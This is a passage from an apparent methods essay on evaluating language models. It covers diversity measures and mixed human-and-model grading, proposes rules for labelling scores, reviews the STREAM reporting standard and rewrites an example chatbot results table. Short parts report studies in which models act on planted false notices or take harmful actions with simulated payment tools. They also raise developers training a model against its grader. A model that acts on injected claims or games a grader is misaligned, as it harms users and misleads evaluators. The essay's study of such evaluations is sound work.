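People can judge diversity fairly well when shown several outputs at once, an approach Hashimoto and colleagues considered but dismissed as expensive and unnecessary. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* had crowdworkers write sets of five responses that either differed in content or repeated one idea in different words, and had other crowdworkers rate each set's diversity. With the best cutoff, the average ratings distinguished the two kinds of set with 95% accuracy for story endings, 81% for dialogue and 89% for completing a short prompt, compared with 90%, 79% and 82% for the best automatic measures. Rating a whole set also worked better than rating the similarity of every pair in it, and cost a third as much.

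People can therefore judge diversity if the form lets them see it. A narrower question may help too. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), annotators with engineering-related degrees judged whether two solutions to a mathematics problem used the same approach, and they agreed on 80% of the 80 pairs.

Diversity was easier for people to judge than quality in one recent study. In *CreativeInstruct*, Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026) showed three annotators five stories from each of two systems. On the 14 prompts that all three judged, their agreement (kappa) was 0.417 on which system was more diverse and −0.167 on which was better written. Sahu and colleagues dropped quality from the human comparison and measured it automatically, the reverse of what HUSE does. Fourteen prompts are too few to show that people cannot judge story quality.

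#### Letting a model read the set

A model grader can also read sets. GroupEval, which Amin and colleagues introduce, gives a grader eight outputs from one system at a time. The grader scores each for quality and sorts the usable ones into groups with meaningfully different content. The diversity score is

10 × (share of usable outputs) × (entropy of the groups / log 8)

where entropy is higher when there are more groups and their sizes are more equal. Eight different outputs score 10, two groups of four score 3.3, and eight versions of one text score 0. Multiplying by the share of usable outputs matters because random noise is varied too. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) follows the same principle and counts diversity only among valid outputs.

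GroupEval gives different results from scores for single outputs. In one comparison, a text generator had a perplexity 4.6 times better than another's. The grader gave both the same quality score but rated the first 2.6 points lower for diversity. Amin and colleagues noticed that the first generator often repeated chunks of sensible sentences. They reran parts of the evaluation with four other graders, but have not yet calibrated GroupEval against human judgments. Good human labels may be harder to get for diversity than for quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), annotators agreed considerably less on the diversity measures, which concerned genre, tone and style.

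#### One number or several

NoveltyBench combines quality and diversity in one score, and its rule is also based on an assumption about what the total should mean. In this case, the total represents the value to a user who, after each answer, has an 80% chance of asking for another, up to ten answers. Repeated answers score zero. The first answer has 22% of the total weight, so a model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores about 2.2 out of 10.

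This rule is easier to apply than HUSE because it needs no model probabilities. But the 80% is a choice, and both components are automated. A reward model scores quality, and a classifier predicts whether two answers are equivalent. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labeled themselves, and it matched their labels on 79 of 100 new pairs.

Amin and colleagues instead report quality and diversity separately, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) recommends a profile of several measures because each can miss failures that another detects. Hashimoto and colleagues object that separate scores on unrelated scales don't show whether a gain in quality was worth the loss in diversity. HUSE avoids this problem because it gives quality, diversity and the total score in the same units.

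#### Comparing with human text

HUSE also has a built-in standard for how much diversity to expect, since it compares the model with reference text. MAUVE makes the same comparison without annotators. It converts human and model texts into vectors, sorts them into clusters, and measures how differently the two are distributed across the clusters. Pillutla and colleagues describe MAUVE as a complement to HUSE.

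A diversity score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) describe the sameness of AI-written text as a long-term safety risk because it could make human thought more uniform. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the responses' vectors were. Average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with a baseline of 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated prompts.

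Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any two sensible answers to the same question will be more alike than answers to different questions. When two responses to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs exceeded that threshold, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some of the high similarity therefore remains when the ideas differ, but nobody has measured how similar people's answers to these prompts are.

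That measurement has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small set of crowdworker responses because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The same problem would affect a new HUSE test, because if a model wrote the reference text, a high score would show only that one model writes like another.

### What carries over to safety evaluations

Here too, every component of the score must describe the same system, run in the same way. As with the beam-search mistake, if an evaluator measures helpfulness with the safety filters off and harmful answers with them on, the total describes a system that nobody can use.

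Like diversity, some safety dimensions are properties of a set of outputs, so raters need to see the set. Sycophancy is one, as explained earlier. Unreliable refusal is another, because it shows up only when a model gets the same dangerous request many times. Training can make such problems worse without lowering the score of any single output. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning can narrow a model's outputs to a few types that all earn high rewards.

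The proof behind HUSE does not carry over to a dimension like factual accuracy. HUSE gets trusted labels without annotation because the evaluator already knows which sentences the model wrote, but nobody knows in the same way which medical claims are true. The automated half of HUSE uses probabilities calculated from the model itself, whereas a model grader's verdict on accuracy can be wrong. Replacing the probabilities with such verdicts would produce a score that looks like HUSE but has no guarantee about the direction of its errors.

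Typicality ratings are a poor guide to truth as well. Many people believe that antibiotics cure colds, so annotators might rate a sentence saying so as very typical. The rating form included an instruction to consider whether a headline was factually correct, but this helps only if the crowdworkers know the facts.

HUSE's one-sided guarantee could justify holding a model back, but it can't give a developer the evidence of safety needed to release one. Rare failures also barely affect the ideal score, because it measures overlap. If a health chatbot matched a panel of doctors perfectly except that one answer in 1,000 recommended a fatal dose, its ideal score would be 0.999.

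## Naming and reporting the scores

Calling a hybrid score a "human evaluation" can mislead readers, even if the evaluator has piloted the annotators, checked the grader and corrected its scores. Seven rules prevent this, and most add only a few words to a paper.

1. Use "human evaluation" only for components that people judged. Call a total with an automated component a mixed score.
2. Name the scorer beside every number, in the row or the column heading.
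3. Report the components first and the total, if there is one, after them.
4. Explain why people did not judge the automated dimension, and give the result of the pilot they failed.
5. Give the automated scorer's version, its instructions and its error rates against trusted labels.
6. Show how the systems rank without the automated component.
7. State whether anyone trained a tested system against the same scorer.

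The first rule applies to vaguer labels too. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates how web content changes when writers keep adapting it to an AI ranking system. Its abstract refers to "independently judged document quality". The judge was the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, and it was independent in that other companies' models had ranked and rewritten the documents. The body of the paper explains this clearly, but someone who reads only the abstract could easily think people had judged the documents, so "model-judged" would have been a clearer label.

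Some scores need a longer name because both people and a model contributed to them. If doctors' labels were used to correct a model grader's scores, the corrected scores are "model-graded, corrected with doctors' labels". If annotators saw a model's verdict before rating, their ratings are "AI-assisted". A model grader that has been validated against people is still called a model grader.

The second and third rules matter because readers copy tables without the methods section. Hackenburg and colleagues followed both rules in their persuasion study, which kept participants' changes of opinion separate from the model-graded accuracy of the chatbots' claims.

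Readers can use the pilot result in the fourth rule to tell a dimension that people cannot judge from one that was just expensive to rate, and to decide whether better instructions or better annotators would have been enough.

To meet the fifth rule, the evaluator should give the model's exact version and the date of the run, because a company can change the model behind a product name. The evaluator should also report error rates separately for each dimension. In *CHASE*, three annotators rated 60 documents on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, but Gao and colleagues report a single correlation with the model judge, 0.58, for all three. Readers can't tell whether the judge is worse at accuracy than at usefulness.

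The sixth rule is to include the sensitivity check described earlier, which takes one extra row. The seventh covers the problem raised earlier with GPT-5's sycophancy scores. An outside evaluator often cannot find out whether a developer trained against the scorer. In that case the right answer is "unknown", which is more informative than leaving the answer out.

### A study that kept its automated grades apart

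In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on false notices, such as an invented deadline. In a small early study, they gave two models 20 false claims each, with and without a "prebunk", a message that warns about misleading claims and refutes an example. They measured whether the model acted on the claim in its reply.

An automated pass first labeled the replies to check whether they could be graded. People then graded all 100 replies to false claims without knowing which had followed a prebunk. Kanaan and colleagues excluded the automated grades from the analysis because they considered a language model grading a language model's output "circular in a way a reviewer would rightly object to". They still published the main result under each set of grades. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a model acting on the claim without the prebunk,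 divided by the odds with it.

| Grades | Odds ratio | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, with a third reviewing some replies | 3.97 | 0.008 |
| First annotator alone | 3.50 | 0.016 |
| Second annotator alone | 3.09 | 0.029 |
| Automated first pass | 2.38 | 0.116 |

The prebunk seems to help with any of the human grades, but with the automated grades the effect could be chance. This difference may come from only a few of the 80 replies compared, since regrading a single one can lower the ratio from 3.97 to 3.50. The table is therefore weak evidence that the automated pass graded poorly, but it does show that the conclusion depends on who graded.

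Kanaan and colleagues write that the automated pass contributed to no reported result, but it helped decide which human grades the third annotator reviewed. Ten of the 20 replies on that annotator's sheet were there because the first annotator had disagreed with the automated pass. This probably changed little, since on the 60 replies that two people graded, they disagreed only twice about whether the model had acted. An evaluator who uses an automated score to choose items for human review should disclose that, as Kanaan and colleagues do, because the score then has some influence on the human result.

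They also followed the fifth rule in a second experiment, which gave a model simulated tools, such as one for sending payments. A simple program counted a trial as harmful if the model used a particular tool in a particular way. Three annotators then checked 48 trials. They were unanimous on 45 but agreed with the program on only about two-thirds, partly because the program missed harmful actions taken with a different tool.

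In the main comparison, one kind of prebunk beat a plain warning by 21 percentage points, and still by 19.5 after correction for the program's estimated errors. A reader can reasonably trust this comparison while distrusting the program's result on any single trial. Publishing only the 21-point difference would have hidden the reason to distrust individual results.

### STREAM's two sets of grading questions

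In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria, covering everything from the threat a test relates to to how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion and half a point for meeting its stated minimum.

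Under STREAM, only information in the report counts, so a developer can't rely on readers looking up the original benchmark paper. Because STREAM assesses only the reporting, a report on a badly graded test can earn full marks if it describes the grading fully.

For tests that are not multiple choice, STREAM has three criteria for human grading and three for model grading.

| | If people graded | If a model graded |
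|---|---|---|
| Grader | Minimum: qualifications and affiliation<br>Full credit: number, recruitment and any training | Minimum: the base model<br>Full credit: any fine-tuning or other changes |
| Process | Minimum: the instructions, and whether graders were blind to the source<br>Full credit: graders per item, and how they settled disagreements | Minimum: the instructions, and what the grader rewarded<br>Full credit: an example prompt, the number of grades per answer and how the developer combined them |
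| Check | Minimum: whether graders agreed well<br>Full credit: a statistic such as kappa | Minimum: whether the developer compared the grader with people, with another model or with nothing<br>Full credit: a measure of agreement and the share of the test it covers, or a reason for making no comparison |

Each set begins with its own "if", and no rule covers an evaluation that uses both kinds of grader. Read literally, both conditions are then true, so the developer should answer both sets. But the developer could do that without saying which dimensions each set applies to. For example, the developer could report that seven annotators rated the answers with high agreement, that a language model also graded them, and that this model was compared with another one. Even if all of that were true, readers would not know that no person had scored factual accuracy.

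When a test mixes multiple-choice and open questions, STREAM requires the report to give the proportion of each. Its guidance on mixing human and model graders is weaker, and a similar requirement to report what share of the score came from each would fix most of the problem.

Full credit also requires reporting any scoring detail that readers would not guess and that could meaningfully affect the results, which arguably includes a hidden automated component. However, McCaslin and colleagues admit that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a report has ignored a "where applicable" item, and an omission that nobody can see won't lower the score.

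In the chatbot example, the developer needs to complete only the human set for clarity, helpfulness and tone. The developer can describe the sample and the process once, but should report agreement separately for each dimension. Factual accuracy needs both sets, even though a model scored it, because two groups of people were also involved: the annotators who failed the pilot and the doctors who supplied the trusted labels. Readers need to know who they were, what they saw and how well they agreed.

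STREAM includes a question about how well a grader agrees with people or with another model. On a dimension that people judge badly, a grader can score well on either comparison by making the same errors, so the report should also state how many known errors the grader caught and how many correct answers it wrongly flagged. STREAM also has a question about whether test material leaked into the training data, but none about whether the developer trained the model against the grader.

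In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest when they published that October. The table counts the criteria that each report met at least partly.

| Report | Best result for a single test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 applicable criteria |
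| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

There were seven criteria that no report met, including the one that requires an example question. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were marking the reports against their own standard, but they invited the companies to dispute the marks. The reports are now more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

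One of their examples shows how much the scoring method can matter. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for the single correct option. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended asking for every correct option. Scored that way, o3 got 44% and o1 got 35%. The test kept the same name, although only the second method showed that o3 was better.

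### Guidance for human or automated evaluations

Most other guidance covers human evaluation or automated evaluation, and a hybrid score falls between them.

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, 2022) is a form for recording how researchers ran a human evaluation of language technology. Researchers fill in one section separately for each quality that people rated, giving its definition, the rating scale and what the annotators were asked, so the form is a useful way to check a suspicious total. For the health chatbots, they would have no annotators to describe under factual accuracy. The form has no place for the automatic grader, so an evaluator could use the datasheet for the three human dimensions and STREAM's model set for the fourth.

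Among official guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's department for innovation, science and economic development (ISED), comes closest to covering what evaluators should report about a hybrid score. ISED asks evaluators to publish the version and prompt of a model grader, or the rubric they gave to human raters, and to explain why they chose that method. It also asks them to say how extensively people audited the automated scores and to disclose their relationship with the developer.

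ISED warns that a model grader can make systematic errors, for example when counting refusals, and says that human reviewers can catch and correct them by spot-checking. Annotators who failed the pilot could not catch and correct the grader's errors on factual accuracy, so the report has to state who checked those scores and how well that person did on planted errors.

NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which aims to encourage voluntary practices. In July, an international network of government AI institutes published its own guide to automated evaluations (NAAIMES, 2026). The guide doesn't cover building new evaluations or interpreting results. Choosing a grader for one dimension of a new test is part of building it, and deciding what to call the total is arguably part of interpreting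 the results.

### The chatbot table, rewritten

The misleading version needs only one row of numbers.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluation score | 80.25 | 82.75 |

Its caption might read "Human evaluation of clarity, helpfulness, tone and factual accuracy".

For the honest version, suppose doctors labeled 200 random answers from each chatbot. After correction with their labels, A's accuracy score stays at 76 and B's falls from 90 to 84, each with a standard error of about 2 points. As before, each human score has a standard error of 1.5 points, and the errors are independent.

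| Dimension | Scorer | A | B | B minus A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Annotators | 82 | 80 | −2 (−6.2 to 2.2) |
| Helpfulness | Annotators | 78 | 77 | −1 (−5.2 to 3.2) |
| Tone | Annotators | 85 | 84 | −1 (−5.2 to 3.2) |
| Average of these three | Annotators | 81.67 | 80.33 | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |
| Factual accuracy, uncorrected | Model grader | 76 | 90 | +14 |
| Factual accuracy, corrected | Model grader and doctors | 76 | 84 | +8 (2.5 to 13.5) |
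| Mixed score | 75% annotators, 25% corrected grader | 80.25 | 81.25 | +1 (−1.3 to 3.3) |

The caption could read:

> We scored two health chatbots from 0 to 100. Annotators without medical training rated clarity, helpfulness and tone. They did not rate factual accuracy because, in a pilot, they caught only 18 of 50 planted medical errors and wrongly flagged 6 of 50 correct answers. A model grader (version, date and instructions in the appendix) scored accuracy instead. It caught 28 of the same errors and wrongly flagged 1 correct answer. We corrected its scores with doctors' labels for 200 random answers from each chatbot. We do not know whether either developer trained its chatbot against this grader. The mixed score weights the four dimensions equally.

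The pilot figures justify the substitution. At those rates, the annotators would have measured a true accuracy gap of 8 points as about 2.

The rewritten table also changes the conclusion. B no longer has a clear overall lead, because the interval for the mixed score includes zero. The only clear difference is in factual accuracy, and the misleading version did not show accuracy at all. The sentence for the abstract could be:

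> B scored 8 points higher than A on factual accuracy, based on a language model's grades corrected with doctors' labels. Human ratings of clarity, helpfulness and tone showed no clear difference between the two.

Without the doctors' labels, the evaluator would have to claim less: "An unchecked model grader scored B 14 points higher on factual accuracy, while human ratings of clarity, helpfulness and tone showed no clear difference." Paying for some labels would let the evaluator check the grader and drop the word "unchecked."

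### Objections to fuller reporting

The most common objection will probably be that the new table takes too much space. It has seven rows instead of one, and its caption is about a hundred words long. Most of the caption can move to an appendix if a journal objects, but the scorer's name should stay beside the number. Even a leaderboard with one column has room for "mixed score (25% model-graded)". McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for STREAM and found that many of its criteria take only a few sentences to address. Their template for a whole report is three pages long.

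Disclosing a grader's instructions can also expose the test. The instructions may contain model answers to hazardous questions, and a developer who has the instructions can train a model to satisfy the grader. This problem affects only part of the fifth rule, because a report can give the grader's name, version and error rates without revealing anything about the questions.

STREAM accepts redacted examples of the instructions. A report also still gets credit if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, has seen the sensitive details and says so in the report. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies and the developer. An evaluator could publish the general grading criteria and keep the answers to individual questions private. Outsiders then can't rerun the grader, so somebody independent should do it for them.

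The objection about discouraging automation is harder to answer. An evaluator who expects reviewers to distrust a model grader could drop the accuracy score, keep the label "human evaluation" and rank health chatbots on style alone, which would make the label more accurate but the evaluation worse. This fear is realistic, since Kanaan and colleagues mention reviewers when they explain why they set their automated grades aside.

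Their argument about circularity is too strong as a general rule, because it applies only to a grader that nobody has checked against anything except other models. Planted errors and doctors' labels come from outside the model, so checking the grader against them avoids the circularity. Reviewers should ask how the grader performed on them before rejecting it. Open reporting can even help the case for automation. The caption above shows that the grader caught ten more planted errors than the annotators did, which the misleading table could not show.

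STREAM's marking scheme gives full credit to a report that states that nobody validated the grader and explains why. This removes a reason to hide the omission, but it also weakens the incentive to validate the grader.

### How to check a suspicious "human evaluation"

Readers who suspect that a human score contains an automated component can often find out from the paper itself.

1. List the components of the total and look for the scorer of each. The appendix may name one that the main text omits. Useful search terms are "judge", "automatic", "rubric", "reward model" and "independent".
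2. Compare the total with the annotation form. If the total has four components, and the form or the agreement figures cover only three, the fourth probably came from somewhere else.
3. Estimate the workload. *CHASE* evaluates 5 to 10 documents for each of 20 queries in six domains, at five points in each of five runs. That makes 15,000 to 30,000 evaluations, and people rated 60 documents. Gao and colleagues say openly that a model did the rest, but the same sum works on a paper that does not.
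4. Check the decimals if there were few ratings. The average of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 3.37. A mismatch can also come from weighting, missing ratings or a typing error, so it is a reason to ask and not proof. With 100 or more ratings, any figure with two decimals is possible.
5. Recover the hidden score. If a total gives *k* components equal weight, the missing one is *k* times the total minus the sum of the others. For chatbot B in the misleading table, that is 4 × 82.75 − (80 + 77 + 84) = 90. Doing this for every system shows whether the ranking depends on the hidden component.
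6. Ask the authors who or what scored the dimension, and request the separate scores. If they do not answer, cite only the components that people clearly judged, and do not use the total to validate another grader.
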